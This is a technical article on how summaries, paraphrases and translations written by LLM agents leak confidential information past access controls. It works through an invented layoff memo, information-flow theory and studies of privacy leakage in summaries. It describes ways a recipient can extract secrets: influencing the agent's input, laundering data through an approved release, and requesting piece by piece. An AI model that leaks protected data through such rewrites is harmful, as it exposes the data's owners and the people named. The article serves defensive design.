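# LLM Summaries and Paraphrases as Uncontrolled Declassification of Sensitive Data

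## How a summary carries information past an access restriction

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads data, chooses steps and carries them out by calling other software. Organisations now connect such agents to their mail, personnel files and customer records. Much of what the agents write restates other text, as when they summarise a long thread or translate a contract, and some of it goes to people or programs that are not allowed to open the original. Since the 1970s, computer security researchers have studied how restricted information gets out, and they call a deliberate release *declassification*, or downgrading. A summary can have the same effect without anyone deciding to release the information.

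A *source* is a confidential document, record or message. A *privileged agent*, which is allowed to read the source, opens it while working on a task. The agent then produces a *rewrite*, which can be a summary, paraphrase or translation, and sends it to a *recipient*. The recipient is a person, tool or other agent without access to the source. Unless the system's builders have added a mechanism to keep track of the source and its permissions, the recipient gets only the text, with no record of which file it came from or who is allowed to read that file.

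An invented memo will serve as the example throughout:

> We will close the Leeds line on 3 March, and 37 of the site's 120 staff will lose their jobs. We have not told Anna Reyes, who is on medical leave until June.

An agent with access to the memo needs a meeting room for the people planning the closure. It writes to the company's room-booking agent, which may not read the memo:

> A northern site will cut 31 per cent of its staff in early March. One engineer on long leave is not yet informed.

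| In the memo | In the summary | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Reyes | one engineer | name removed, occupation added |
| medical leave until June | long leave | reason and return date removed, length blurred |
| Leeds | a northern site | blurred |
| 3 March | early March | day blurred, month kept |
| 37 of 120 staff | 31 per cent | both counts removed, ratio kept (rounded from 30.8) |
| closure of the line | nothing | removed |
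| staff will go | the site will cut staff | kept |
| has not been told | not yet informed | kept |

The memo does not contain the word "engineer". The agent either guessed it or took it from another file, perhaps a staff directory, so the summary is more specific than its source on this point. *Residual leakage* is protected information that a rewrite still states, such as the job cuts here. A *derived fact* is protected information that the rewrite does not state but that a reader can work out from it. The blurred rows of the table are the obvious places to look for derived facts.

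The booking agent needed only a date, a duration and a number of seats. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for limiting what agents share with each other, describes the same mismatch in a scheduling task. One agent has the reasons a user is unavailable, and the coordinator needs only a single feasible time, but the usual workflow sends the whole pattern of availability or a summary of the reasons.

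### Permission to read and permission to release

Access control ordinarily protects a file like the memo with a rule about who may open it. The system applies the rule when an agent opens the file, and the privileged agent passed that check legitimately. Its summary is a new object with whatever permissions the messaging system gives to messages. The booking agent reads the summary without opening the memo, so the system never checks whether that agent may open the memo. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) observed that most access control mechanisms govern immediate access to an object and don't account for where its contents can travel afterwards.

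Stricter file permissions do not stop summaries from leaking restricted information. As *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains, to keep a secret by access control alone, an administrator would have to grant access only to programs that will not pass it on, and access control cannot identify those programs.

The problem is worse with agents, because they often need lasting access to do their work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a coding agent that holds a secret key for uploading software to a server. Access control can only grant or deny the key, and the agent needs it. The owner wants the key to go only to that server, but access control can't enforce this. The memo poses the same problem but is harder to protect. A filter can search for the key because it is a fixed string, but the memo's content can be disclosed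 in any wording.

Permission to read a source is therefore separate from permission to release facts derived from it. Xu and colleagues point out that an agent may be authorized to inspect a private record and still send more information than the next step of the task requires. File systems record who may read a file, but the rules about releasing its contents are often unwritten. Staff simply know, for example, not to discuss redundancies with whoever books the rooms.

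### Labels and joins

To make the rule about release explicit, a system needs a mark that stays with the information when it leaves the file. This mark, called a *label*, records who may read the data, either as a level ("Confidential") or as a list of readers. The simplest scheme has two levels, secret and public, and forbids secret information from flowing into a public place. Here the memo is secret and the booking agent's inbox is public.

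Under Denning's definition, information flows from one item to another whenever the first affects the value of the second, even if none of the wording is carried over. The "31 per cent" in the summary therefore flowed from the memo, although the memo does not contain that figure.

When a text has several sources, the rule is to label it with the *join* of their labels, which makes it as restricted as all the sources together. Secret joined with public, for example, gives secret. Denning supports this rule by supposing that a system let a program store *a* + *b* somewhere but forbade it to store *a* there. The program could set *b* to zero and store the sum, which would equal *a*. The equivalent for documents would be to staple a blank public page to a secret memo and label the bundle public.

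When labels are lists of permitted readers, the join keeps only the people who appear on every list. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes prototypes that attach labels to agents' data, gives an office example. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. One message, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who asks about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first message, and only Alex and Marco may read the second, so only Alex may read a reply that the agent writes after reading both. Without the labels, the agent might have answered Marco's question. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the join would have included him and the agent could have sent him the reply.

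*Taint tracking* automates this bookkeeping by carrying labels from whatever a program reads to whatever it produces. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that this is awkward with language models because a model works on one stream of text that may mix several sources. Some systems do it anyway. In the design of *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a summary of a classified document is itself classified. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, reports that since July 2026, files generated by the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot inherit the highest label among the data used.

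### Why some release is unavoidable

The strictest requirement on the privileged agent is *noninterference*, which means that changing the secret changes nothing the recipient can observe. Let *s*(*m*) be everything the recipient observes when the secret is *m* and all public inputs stay fixed. Noninterference holds if *s*(*m*) = *s*(*n*) for every pair of possible secrets *m* and *n*. For example, if the agent runs once on each of two memos that differ only in their secret content, the recipient must observe the same thing both times.

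The Leeds summary fails the test because its wording depends on the memo. If the memo said 12 instead of 37, the summary would have to say 10 per cent, and if the plant were in Plymouth, the summary could not say "northern". A vaguer summary such as "There will be staffing changes at one site" also fails, because it would have read differently if the memo had been about the canteen. Denning showed that a program leaks information even by not performing a step when the step depends on a secret. Similarly, an agent that writes to the booking system only when redundancies are coming reveals information by writing at all.

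Noninterference permits a rewrite only if its wording, and whether it is sent, would be the same whatever the secret parts of the source contained. A standard acknowledgement of receipt passes, as does a summary drawn only from public passages. Nearly every summary anyone would ask for is useful because it depends on the source, and noninterference forbids that dependence for the secret parts.

The problem is older than language models. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands list ordinary programs that noninterference rejects. One computes the average of a secret table of salaries, and that average changes if any single salary changes. Another checks passwords, and even a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) judge noninterference too restrictive for agents because it would in effect bar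 an agent that might have read something secret from later using any tool with publicly visible effects.

So an agent that reads secrets and deals with outsiders needs some declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by what a system releases, who releases it, where in the system and when. *Uncontrolled declassification* is a release for which no rule or authorised person determined any of these. The message to the booking agent is an example. The sending agent needed to book a room, and its request also disclosed the redundancies.

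### Two problems that look similar

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. That information is stored in the model, so anyone who can query the model may be able to extract it. The Leeds memo was never in the training data. The agent read it just before writing, so a model that had memorised nothing would have leaked it too.

The other related problem is oversharing, where users have access to files that nobody meant them to see. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comic sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals and learns, from a file marked "Don't Share", that her job ends in February. Microsoft says Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view, but forgotten group memberships and company-wide sites often give them access to a great deal. Brenda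 could have opened the file herself, and an administrator could have solved the problem by correcting its permissions. At Leeds the permissions are already correct, and the booking agent got information from the memo without being able to open it.

Reports from companies do not always distinguish between the two. Michael Bargury, whose firm Zenity sells monitoring for agents, told John of "many cases" in which agents had revealed material information to employees who should not have had it, a description that could fit either.

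### Is rewriting enough?

Some summaries of secret documents are plainly harmless, and others plainly are not. The question is whether the fact that an authorised agent rewrote the source is enough, by itself, to justify lowering the label and giving the new text to people who could not read the source.

Some would argue that a summary is a new text and should get a new label instead of inheriting its source's. A personal assistant who reads the director's confidential mail may tell callers that the director can't meet on Thursday, and nobody treats that statement as confidential just because the assistant has seen the mail. A summary is also too short to contain most of its source's detail, and a competent writer leaves out the names. They could add that keeping the source's label on everything an agent writes would be unworkable. Sabelfeld and Myers describe *label creep*, the tendency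 of joined labels to grow more restrictive, and conclude that it makes systems that label data as they run too restrictive for general use.

The brevity argument is better for a forty-page report than for the memo, which has 27 words to the summary's 23.

A release can also be defended on the ground that the data's owner authorized it. In one established model, which Sabelfeld and Sands describe, a release is safe if the owner named in the data's label performs it, and the argument treats an agent following the owner's instructions as the owner. Working systems come close to this. A sample policy in Microsoft's account lets an agent post to a group chat whenever everything the agent has read comes from trusted sources; otherwise, the policy checks whether the chat's members may see the content. Costa and colleagues reason that a disclosure no outsider could have provoked can be assumed to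 be intentional. Under such a policy, the agent would send the Leeds summary without asking anyone. Yet they also warn that models make mistakes even when all their data is trustworthy, and the memo's owner had asked only for a room. The assumption of intent is sound against attackers who plant instructions in an agent's mail, but much weaker when the agent itself discloses too much.

The best evidence that rewriting can reduce leaks comes from an experiment by Xu and colleagues. They tested three small open models on 200 scenarios each, in which agents holding private information had to coordinate. When the agents shared their information raw, forbidden values appeared in their internal traffic (messages, tool calls, logs and memory) at a rate of 0.312. When a rewriting step replaced the raw content with a short message, the rate fell to 0.009. The rate for paraphrased forbidden content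 fell from 0.438 to 0.038. The researchers also trained or prompted five attackers to guess the secret, and measured how much better they did with the internal traffic than with the public result alone. Rewriting reduced the most successful attacker's gain from 32.6 percentage points to 6.3.

That is a large reduction, and it is evidence that rewriting can help. But the rewriting step in the experiment released short receipts in a form designed for the task, which are very different from a free summary written by an agent trying to book a room. Xu and colleagues are more wary of free rewriting. In their scheduling case, an agent can remove words such as "medical" and "legal" and still leave a pattern of unavailable hours from which a reader may infer the reason.

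## What declassification theory asks of a release: what, who, where and when

Noninterference excludes almost every useful summary, so a workable rule for releases has to be weaker but still block the Leeds message. By the mid-2000s researchers had proposed more than a dozen weaker rules, which Sabelfeld and Sands found had largely unrelated goals. They sorted these goals into four dimensions (what, who, where and when) and warned that a policy covering only one gives partial assurance, much as a network is only as secure as the weakest point on its perimeter.

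### What: the secrets a recipient may tell apart

Suppose the secret is a whole number. To a recipient who knows nothing about it, all numbers look equally possible. A recipient who knows only whether it is odd or even can tell 37 from 38, but not 37 from 39. Sabelfeld and Sands describe each such state of knowledge as an *equivalence relation*, which divides the possible secrets into groups whose members look the same to the recipient. The relation for odd and even is:

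> *m* Parity *n* if and only if *m* mod 2 = *n* mod 2

As before, let *s*(*m*) be everything the recipient observes when the secret is *m*. A system reveals at most the parity of the secret if:

> for all *m* and *n*, if *m* Parity *n*, then *s*(*m*) = *s*(*n*)

Noninterference is the special case where all secrets belong to a single group. Counting leaked bits is a coarser version of the same idea, because it limits the number of groups without specifying which secrets belong together.

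The rule also works for documents. Two memos belong in the same group if the people planning the closure would need the same room at the same time in both cases, and the agent must send the same message for both memos. A request for "a room for eight, Tuesday from two to four" passes this test. The Leeds summary fails it because its percentage changes with the number of job losses, even when the planners need the same room.

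Dividing all possible memos into groups is awkward in practice. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, offer a more convenient notation. The programmer marks certain expressions with the word `declassify`, and these *escape hatches* together form the policy. With two levels, secret and public, a program satisfies *delimited release* under this condition:

> Let *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ be the escape hatches. For all starting states *M* and *N* with the same public data, if *e*ᵢ(*M*) = *e*ᵢ(*N*) for every *i*, then the program produces the same public output from *M* and *N* (provided both runs finish).

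Their first example releases an average salary:

```
avg := declassify((h1 + ... + hn) / n)
```

If two employees swap salaries, the average stays the same, so the output must too. Now suppose the program copies the first employee's salary over everyone else's before computing the average. The line with `declassify` has not changed, but it now publishes one person's salary. This program violates the definition. If one of two employees earns 2 and the other earns 3, the true average is 2.5 whichever of them earns more, so the output should be the same in both cases. The altered program instead prints 2 in one case and 3 in the other. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a *laundering attack* because it passes a secret through an approved release of something else.

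An agent can launder data by accident. If the company lets the booking agent see a meeting's title and the privileged agent composes that title, it can write "Leeds redundancies, 37 of 120" and formally have released only a title. Sabelfeld and Myers prevent the equivalent in programs with an automatic check that rejects any program that changes a variable before declassifying it. The check is stricter than the definition, because it also rejects a program that replaces a number with its parity and then releases the result, even though this reveals less than the escape hatch allows.

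Escape hatches also make a policy easy to read. To permit the Leeds summary, someone would have to write hatches for the region of the site, the proportion of staff leaving, the part of the month, and the fact that a colleague on long leave has not heard the news. A manager would be very unlikely to approve that list for a room booking. However, the method cannot express "either of these facts, but not both", because it treats everything in a hatch as released. A company that would let the booking agent learn the region or the month, but not both, needs a different rule.

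### Why permission to translate is permission to disclose

Delimited release has a consequence that bears directly on rewriting. Let *h* be a secret and *f* a function that can be undone, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Suppose a policy permits the release of *f*(*h*). Two states have the same value of *f*(*h*) exactly when they have the same value of *h*. The two hatches therefore group the possible secrets in the same way, and as policies they are identical. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that the following program is secure under the definition for every such *f*:

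```
l := declassify(f(h))
l := h
```

The program releases the transformed secret, *f*(*h*), and then the secret itself, *h*. Under the definition, the second line reveals no new information, because anyone with *f*(*h*) could in principle recover *h*.

Let *f* be translation into German. A faithful translator never gives two memos with different facts the same German text, since one of the translations would then be wrong. Someone who reads the German version can therefore tell whether the memo said 37 job losses or 12, Leeds or Plymouth, and Anna Reyes or another employee. A policy that allows the booking agent to receive the translation gives it access to every fact in the memo.

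Real translation is not perfectly reversible. "Lose their jobs" and "be made redundant" may become the same German phrase, and a reader translating back could not tell which the author wrote. But the company's secret is the closure, so the choice of phrase matters only to someone protecting the author's style. The argument requires only that statements of different facts remain different in translation. A close paraphrase does the same within one language. Memos that differ only in wording may yield the same paraphrase, but memos that differ in fact rarely will, so the paraphrase releases about as much as the source.

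Encryption seems to be a counterexample, since anyone with the key can undo it and people still send encrypted secrets over public networks. Sabelfeld and Sands acknowledge that the delimited release model does not account for how hard such functions are to invert. Other definitions consider the attacker's computing time. They can justify releasing encrypted text, because recovering the original without the key would take too long, but not a translation, which any bilingual reader or free translation program can reverse in moments.

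Summaries differ from paraphrases because they discard facts. The Leeds summary would fit a memo about Hull, or one with a closure date of 4 March, but not one with 12 redundancies out of 120. Disclosure depends on which sources the recipient can now rule out, not on the amount of rewording, so a text that shares no phrase with its source can still let the recipient rule out nearly every alternative.

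### Who: ownership and influence

A rule about content does not settle who may invoke it. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, addressed this by recording owners in the label. Each part of a label names an owner and the readers that owner accepts. The HR director might own the closure plan, while the occupational health department owns the information about Anna Reyes's leave. The memo's label would then be:

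> {HR director: HR director, planners; Occupational health: HR director}

Every owner must agree to a reader, so here only the HR director may read the memo. A program can relax only the parts of a label that belong to the people it runs for. If the agent works for the HR director, it can add the booking agent to the readers of the closure plan, but not to the readers of the medical leave. Text derived from both carries both restrictions, so releasing the sentence about the engineer requires occupational health's consent, even though the director asked for the room.

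Their medical example involves a program much like a summariser. Researchers want to study patients' records, and the patients agree on condition that names and other identifying details are left out. A trusted program, the data extractor, reads the records and gives the researchers an abridged version under a new label. It can change the label because it has the patients' authority. The model checks only that authority, so the patients have to trust the extractor to produce a version that protects them.

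It therefore matters how much of a system has the authority to declassify. In a later paper, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov describe a tax program that combines a customer's figures with its maker's private database. Neither party may read the intermediate results. The program has to remove the maker's restriction before the customer can see the finished form, and Myers and Liskov recommend giving the authority to do so only to the small part of the program that performs this last step. An agent that reads, writes and sends under its owner's full authority has no such part, so any sentence it produces goes out with the owner's apparent consent.

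Ownership alone does not stop an outsider from steering a release that the owner has authorised. Zdancewic and Myers proposed *robust declassification* to deal with this. The idea is that an active attacker, who can change some of the system's inputs or code, must learn no more than a passive one, who only watches. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, turn it into a condition on programs. Leaving aside runs that never finish, it amounts to this:

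> For all secrets *M* and *N* and all attacker contributions *a* and *a*′, if the attacker cannot tell *M* from *N* after contributing *a*, the attacker cannot tell them apart after contributing *a*′.

Suppose an agent summarises a mail thread that includes messages from the recipient, a booking agent, whose last message reads: "Please give the reason for the meeting and anyone affected, so that we can set priorities." Without that message, the privileged agent would ask for a room for eight, whether the memo gave 37 redundancies or 12. With it, the agent explains the purpose of the meeting, so the two memos produce different texts and the release is not robust. The same would be true if the recipient had commented on the source document or written the request for a summary. The recipient need not be malicious, since the "attacker" in the definition can be an ordinary user.

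Surprisingly, the original Leeds message counts as a robust release if the booking agent contributed nothing to what the privileged agent read, because the booking agent then had no influence over the release. Sabelfeld and Sands explain that robustness treats any leak as intended unless an active attacker can affect it. Like the similar assumption by Costa and colleagues, this condition does not prevent an agent from volunteering too much information.

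Myers and colleagues enforce robustness with a check that permits a declassification only if untrusted data has affected neither the value to be released nor the decision to release it. This check is hard for a language model to pass because everything in the model's input can influence every word of its output, so a single sentence from the recipient is enough to disqualify the whole text. One remedy is to have the model write the summary before it sees anything from the recipient. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) draws on robust declassification to make a related distinction between influence from low-trust text and authority to release.

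Some recipients should be able to influence what is released. Myers and colleagues give the example of a shop that sells information and lets an untrusted buyer choose between two secret items. The sale is not robust because the buyer's choice affects what the shop releases, but the shop doesn't mind which item the buyer takes. They therefore add an operation called *endorsement*, which marks an untrusted value as acceptable for a particular decision. The relaxed condition, *qualified robustness*, treats the endorsed value as if it could have been anything. A booking agent could similarly choose whether to ask for the date, the duration or the number of seats.

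A recipient who repeatedly chooses what to receive can learn more than the owner meant to release. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop record at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase but does not specify who picks the digits. An attacker can ask for different digits each time and have all 16 after four purchases, even though each release obeys the four-digit limit. In the same way, a recipient can assemble the memo by asking for one summary by site, another by month and a third by job title. The owner should offer a choice only if it would be acceptable for the recipient to have every option.

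### Where: a single way out

Sabelfeld and Sands distinguish two meanings of "where". One specifies from which level to which other level information may flow. The other specifies which lines of a program may release information. Both let a designer permit releases in one part of a system and forbid them in the rest.

The usual formal tool is *intransitive noninterference*. In an ordinary scheme of security levels, permission to flow is transitive, so if information may go from A to B and from B to C, it may also go directly from A to C. An intransitive policy drops this assumption, so it can let secret information flow to a declassifier, and let the declassifier send information to the public level, while forbidding any direct flow from secret to public. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, credits Haigh and Young with the appropriate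 definition for such policies and gives a method for proving that a system satisfies it.

An agent that can send mail, post to chats, open support tickets and call other agents has a direct route from secret to public through each of those tools. The Leeds summary left through an ordinary message to a colleague's software. To satisfy the intransitive policy, the company would have to close all the direct routes and send every outgoing text through a release step. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes such an arrangement for agents. Every action that writes data passes through one boundary, where a function called `declassify` must return "SAFE", which it does only if the proposed text does not derive from any protected record. Despite its name, the function blocks anything based on the secret, so a useful summary of the memo would never pass.

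The function is itself a call to a language model, which checks whether the text is related in meaning to the protected records. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses ordinary trusted code. A model may propose a value, such as a time interval, but only the code can check it, put it into a standard form and approve it for a particular destination. These narrow typed releases are what delimited release calls escape hatches.

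Sending every release through one declassifier is of limited use if it will release the wrong data. Myers and colleagues demonstrate this with a login program that computes a hash (a scrambled version) of a password and declassifies the result to compare it with a stored value. An attacker makes the program process a different secret as though it were the password, and supplies a guess to compare it with. The comparison reveals whether the guess was right. Everything went through the approved declassifier, so a typical intransitive policy accepts the program. Robust declassification rejects it because the attacker's guess influenced the release. Similarly, a mail gateway that only guarantees that all messages pass through it would forward the Leeds summary.

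### When: release after a time or an event

A secret may need protection only for a while. The company will eventually announce the closure, and after that the 31 per cent will be in the local newspaper. Sabelfeld and Sands identify three kinds of rule about time. The first ties a release to an event, as when a shop sends a software key only after confirming payment. The second requires that an attacker need an impractical amount of computation to extract the secret. The third limits the probability of a leak. Sabelfeld and Sands classify it under time, with some hesitation, because it makes leaks rare.

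For the memo, the obvious rule depends on events: no mention of job cuts until the company has told the staff, including Anna Reyes. Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015), in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, give a general form for rules that change while a system runs. They represent an observer's knowledge as the set of starting states that the observer can rule out. Let *K*before and *K*now be that set just before and just after an observation, and let *R*now be the states that the current policy allows the observer to rule out. The condition is:

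> *K*now \ *K*before ⊆ *R*now

The left-hand side contains the states that the observer can newly exclude. The booking agent who reads "31 per cent" can exclude every memo with 12 redundancies out of 120. Those memos are not in *R*now before the announcement, so the message breaks the rule then, but it would be acceptable the day after. Broberg and colleagues prefer this formulation to a comparison of two runs because security is about what someone can deduce from one run. It also suits text, since a reviewer normally has a single summary and wants to know what a reader can deduce from it.

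Information can also travel in stages. Suppose that in February the planning agent may read the memo but may not contact the booking agent. In March it loses access to the memo but may send its notes to the booking agent. At no time do the permissions allow information to go from the memo to the booking agent, but the closure plan can still get there through the notes. Broberg and colleagues call this a *time-transitive flow*. Definitions of security differ on whether to allow it, and Broberg and colleagues advise designers to decide deliberately. The decision is more pressing when agents keep notes between tasks.

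Sabelfeld and Sands caution that the condition for releasing a secret must not itself reveal the secret. If the booking agent asks what the meeting is about and is told "I can't discuss that until the staff have been told", it learns that there is news for the staff. To avoid this, the replying agent would have to give the same refusal for confidential and routine meetings.

### Four principles for checking a release rule

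Sabelfeld and Sands also offer four principles as sanity checks on any definition of secure release. They wrote them for programs with fixed, well-defined behaviour. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same memo can produce different summaries on different runs. The theory can still cover models, because Sabelfeld and Sands had already extended the equivalence-relation approach to probabilistic systems, but the comparison must then be between distributions of outputs. Comparing two individual summaries cannot establish whether there is a leak, because they may differ or match by chance.

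*Conservativity* means that a program with no declassification counts as secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference. This principle carries over well to LLMs. If nobody has authorised a release, the booking agent should receive each possible message with the same probability whatever the secret parts of the memo contain. Exact equality is hard to establish by testing, and Sabelfeld and Sands mention a looser standard that limits the attacker's chance of telling secrets apart to a small constant. The constant has to account for volume, because an agent that leaks in one message out of a thousand and sends ten thousand a day leaks ten times a day.

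*Semantic consistency* means that replacing code that contains no declassification with equivalent code cannot change whether a program is secure. This is a useful standard for a model's output. A checker that rejects "37 people will lose their jobs" should also reject "three dozen staff and one more are going". The standard fits less well when applied to the model's instructions, because programmers can define equivalence for code but not for prompts. Two prompts that mean the same to a person can lead a model to disclose different facts, so a company that has tested one wording of its instructions can't assume that the results hold for another.

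*Monotonicity of release* means that adding a declassification to a secure program cannot make it insecure. In most programming languages that have `declassify`, it only records that a release is permitted and does not change what the program computes. A permission in a prompt, however, can change what the model writes. Adding "you may tell the booking agent the date" could lead the model to explain why the date matters, so the principle can fail. It is safer to keep permissions in a separate policy that ordinary code applies to the finished text. Even then, some sensible policies break the principle. Sabelfeld and Sands mention one that permits the release of either an encrypted message or its key, but not both.

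*Non-occlusion* means that a permitted release must not hide another leak. To show why this needs a principle of its own, Sabelfeld and Sands construct a naive rule. It accepts a program if, for any two runs, either the public sees the same thing or at least one run performs a declassification. The rule satisfies the other three principles. But it also accepts this program:

```
seats := declassify(number_of_planners)
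note  := memo
```

The first line is a legitimate release. The second publishes the memo, but the rule fails to catch it because a declassification has taken place. Non-occlusion applies equally to text, but it is especially hard to maintain in summaries. The leak in the program is on its own line, while a message such as "Room for eight on Tuesday to plan the northern job cuts" puts the permitted and forbidden facts in one sentence. A reviewer who approves the message because the booking needs a date and a number of seats also approves disclosing the job cuts.

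### A rule for each dimension

Several systems combine the dimensions. *Decentralized Delimited Release* joins escape hatches to ownership, so that each party's policy governs its own data, and uses a monitor to stop programs from laundering secrets. The monitor is conservative and blocks some secure runs. *VERONICA* (Schoepe, Murray and Sabelfeld, 2020), a method for proving that multithreaded programs keep their secrets, expresses the whole policy as one condition on the level of the source, the level of the destination, the current state of the system, the value to be released and the command that would release it. This condition covers what, where and when, but it covers who only if the system's state includes the requester's identity.

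*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime system for language-model agents, cites the four dimensions and ties each permission to one release. A permission is valid only for a particular agent, destination and text, and for particular versions of the sources and the policy. Permission to send one message about the memo would not cover a revised message, or the same message after someone had edited the memo. The paper does not claim that the system guarantees noninterference, and the system cannot control what the recipient does with the text after delivery.

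Writing out such rules is laborious but feasible. The lecture slides *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* describe a program of about 4,500 lines that runs an online card game for players who do not trust each other. A table lists what is released at each of the program's 14 points of release, who may release it and where. For example, only the player who holds a secret encryption key may release it, and only during the verification stage. The table has no separate column for when, although stages such as verification partly serve that purpose.

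Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "why" as a further dimension but decided against it, because the reasons for a release are part of a system's design and come before its code. However, an agent often learns the purpose only from the user's prompt, after the design is finished. The prompt would then also have to provide the rules or refer to a policy that does. The table compares the rules that the room booking needs with what an agent gets from the instruction "summarise this".

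| Dimension | Rule a release needs | Rule for the room booking | What "summarise this" supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | The facts that may go, or the sources that must look alike to the recipient | Date, duration and number of seats | A preference for brevity; the model picks the facts |
| Who | Consent from every owner, and no uncontrolled influence by the recipient | The HR director approves the booking details; occupational health must approve any mention of the leave; the booking agent may choose only among the permitted details | A user's request, with no check on ownership; the model treats any text from the recipient as part of its input |
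| Where | A required route through a declassifier to a named destination | One release step, leading only to the booking agent | No destination and no required route |
| When | A time, event or condition, with a refusal that gives nothing away | Booking details now; job cuts only after the company has told the staff | Immediate output |

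## Names, figures and other details that remain in summaries and messages between agents

An instruction such as "summarise this" doesn't specify which facts to include, so the selection depends on the model. To study this selection, researchers give models documents with marked private details and count how many of those details appear in the output. These experiments measure residual leakage, but derived facts need other tests.

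### Three ways to count what remains

Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, tested whether language models can summarise hospital records and asylum decisions without revealing personal details. They looked for names, gender, race, dates and times, and locations, and used three measures (a token is a word or part of a word):

> Private token ratio = private tokens from the source that the summary repeats ÷ all private tokens in the source
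>
> Leaked documents ratio = summaries that repeat at least one private token ÷ all documents tested
>
> True positive rate = identifying phrases that appear in both source and summary ÷ identifying phrases in the source

The three measures can disagree sharply about the same text. The Leeds memo contains four phrases of the kinds the measures cover ("Leeds", "3 March", "Anna Reyes" and "June"), which total six words. The summary sent to the booking agent repeats one of those words, "March", so its private token ratio is one in six, or 17 per cent. The leaked documents ratio is 100 per cent, because there is only one document and it leaked a word. The true positive rate is zero, because no complete phrase survived. None of the measures counts the redundancies, because job losses are not among the five kinds of detail.

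The leaked documents ratio is usually the most relevant measure for deciding whether to release text, because a single leaked name can do harm. The private token ratio is better for judging whether a method reduces the amount that leaks.

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) uses a fourth, narrower measure, the *mention rate*, which is based on patterns that match explicit demographic statements. One set of patterns is strict, and a looser set also catches mentions in context. The paper also trains a classifier to guess a patient's race from a generated summary, and the mention rate helps to show whether the classifier inferred the patient's race or could simply read it.

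### Hospital records and asylum decisions

Hughes and colleagues needed documents full of personal details, but both of their collections were already anonymized. They generated a fictitious person for each document, with a name, age, gender, race, date and place of birth, and address, and had GPT-4o write these details into the text. This protects the real patients and asylum seekers, but GPT-4o decided where the details went.

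Differences between the two collections affect the results. The average hospital record has 1,778 words and 61 personal details, and its reference summary has 375 words. The average asylum decision is longer, at 2,372 words, but has only 13 personal details and a reference summary of about 20 words.

The researchers tested six models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat, two sizes of Llama and two of Qwen) using six prompting methods. The table gives the results on hospital records for three of the models. Each cell shows the private token ratio, followed by the leaked documents ratio in brackets, both in per cent.

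| Prompting method | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 13.4 (99.6) | 19.9 (99.9) | 16.1 (92.3) |
| Summary with an instruction to leave out personal details | 1.9 (47.4) | 3.0 (71.5) | 14.2 (89.7) |
| The same instruction with worked examples | 1.9 (62.0) | 3.8 (73.6) | 14.2 (90.4) |
| Anonymise, then summarise | 3.5 (88.1) | 4.1 (84.2) | 4.3 (71.4) |
| Summarise, then anonymise | 2.3 (71.6) | 3.7 (74.9) | 9.0 (84.2) |
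| Step-by-step reasoning, then a private summary | 3.2 (83.8) | 5.6 (83.5) | 2.7 (57.1) |

Summarising without a privacy instruction removed most of the private words, but almost every summary still contained at least one. Telling GPT-4o to omit personal details cut the share of private words from 19.9 to 3.0 per cent. However, 71.5 per cent of its summaries leaked something, so the instruction was not enough to ensure that an individual summary was safe to send.

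Hughes and colleagues recommend anonymising after summarising. Measured by private token ratio, this order did better than the reverse for four of the six models on hospital records and worse for the other two, including the larger Llama. On asylum decisions, it did better for four models, tied for one and did very slightly worse for one.

The researchers do not test why the order matters, but the amount of text is a likely reason. A model that anonymises a hospital record first has to find about 61 details in 1,778 words, and any it misses can end up in the summary. If anonymisation comes last, the summariser has already dropped most of the details and the model has much less text to check. The final pass also covers the text that will be released, including anything the summariser added. However, this pass still relies on a model's judgement, and three quarters of GPT-4o's hospital summaries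 leaked after it.

Hughes and colleagues also conclude that worked examples increase leakage, but their detailed results only partly support this. On hospital records, adding examples to the privacy instruction raised the private token ratio for three models and lowered it for three. On asylum decisions, the ratio fell for four models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for DeepSeek-Chat. They do not explain the increases, but models may be copying the form of the examples. An anonymised hospital summary in the collection has blanks where the patient's name, the hospital and the date would be, and a model that imitates it may fill them in.

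Step-by-step reasoning had similarly mixed effects. The model first answers questions such as whether the text names anyone or mentions a person's gender, then writes the summary using its answers and the original document. Compared with the simple privacy instruction, this raised the private token ratio for four models on hospital records but for only one on asylum decisions. For the larger Llama it was the best method on hospital records. In one failure, DeepSeek-Chat wrote a summary with a list headed "Removed PII" (personally identifiable information), which gave the person's age as 94 and the name as Annette. The model had produced the list because it was asked to identify private details.

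The researchers also fine-tuned the open models, training them further on pairs of identifiable documents and anonymous summaries. With the simple privacy instruction, fine-tuning cut the smaller Llama's leaked documents ratio on asylum decisions from 87.5 to 0.7 per cent. On hospital records, the same combination raised the ratio from 89.3 to 99.2 per cent. Fine-tuning helped there only together with step-by-step reasoning, which brought the ratio down to 11.2 per cent. On asylum decisions, step-by-step reasoning undid the benefit of fine-tuning, and the ratio rose to 96.8 per cent. A company that fine-tunes a model for private summaries would have to test it on its own kind of document with the exact prompt it plans to use.

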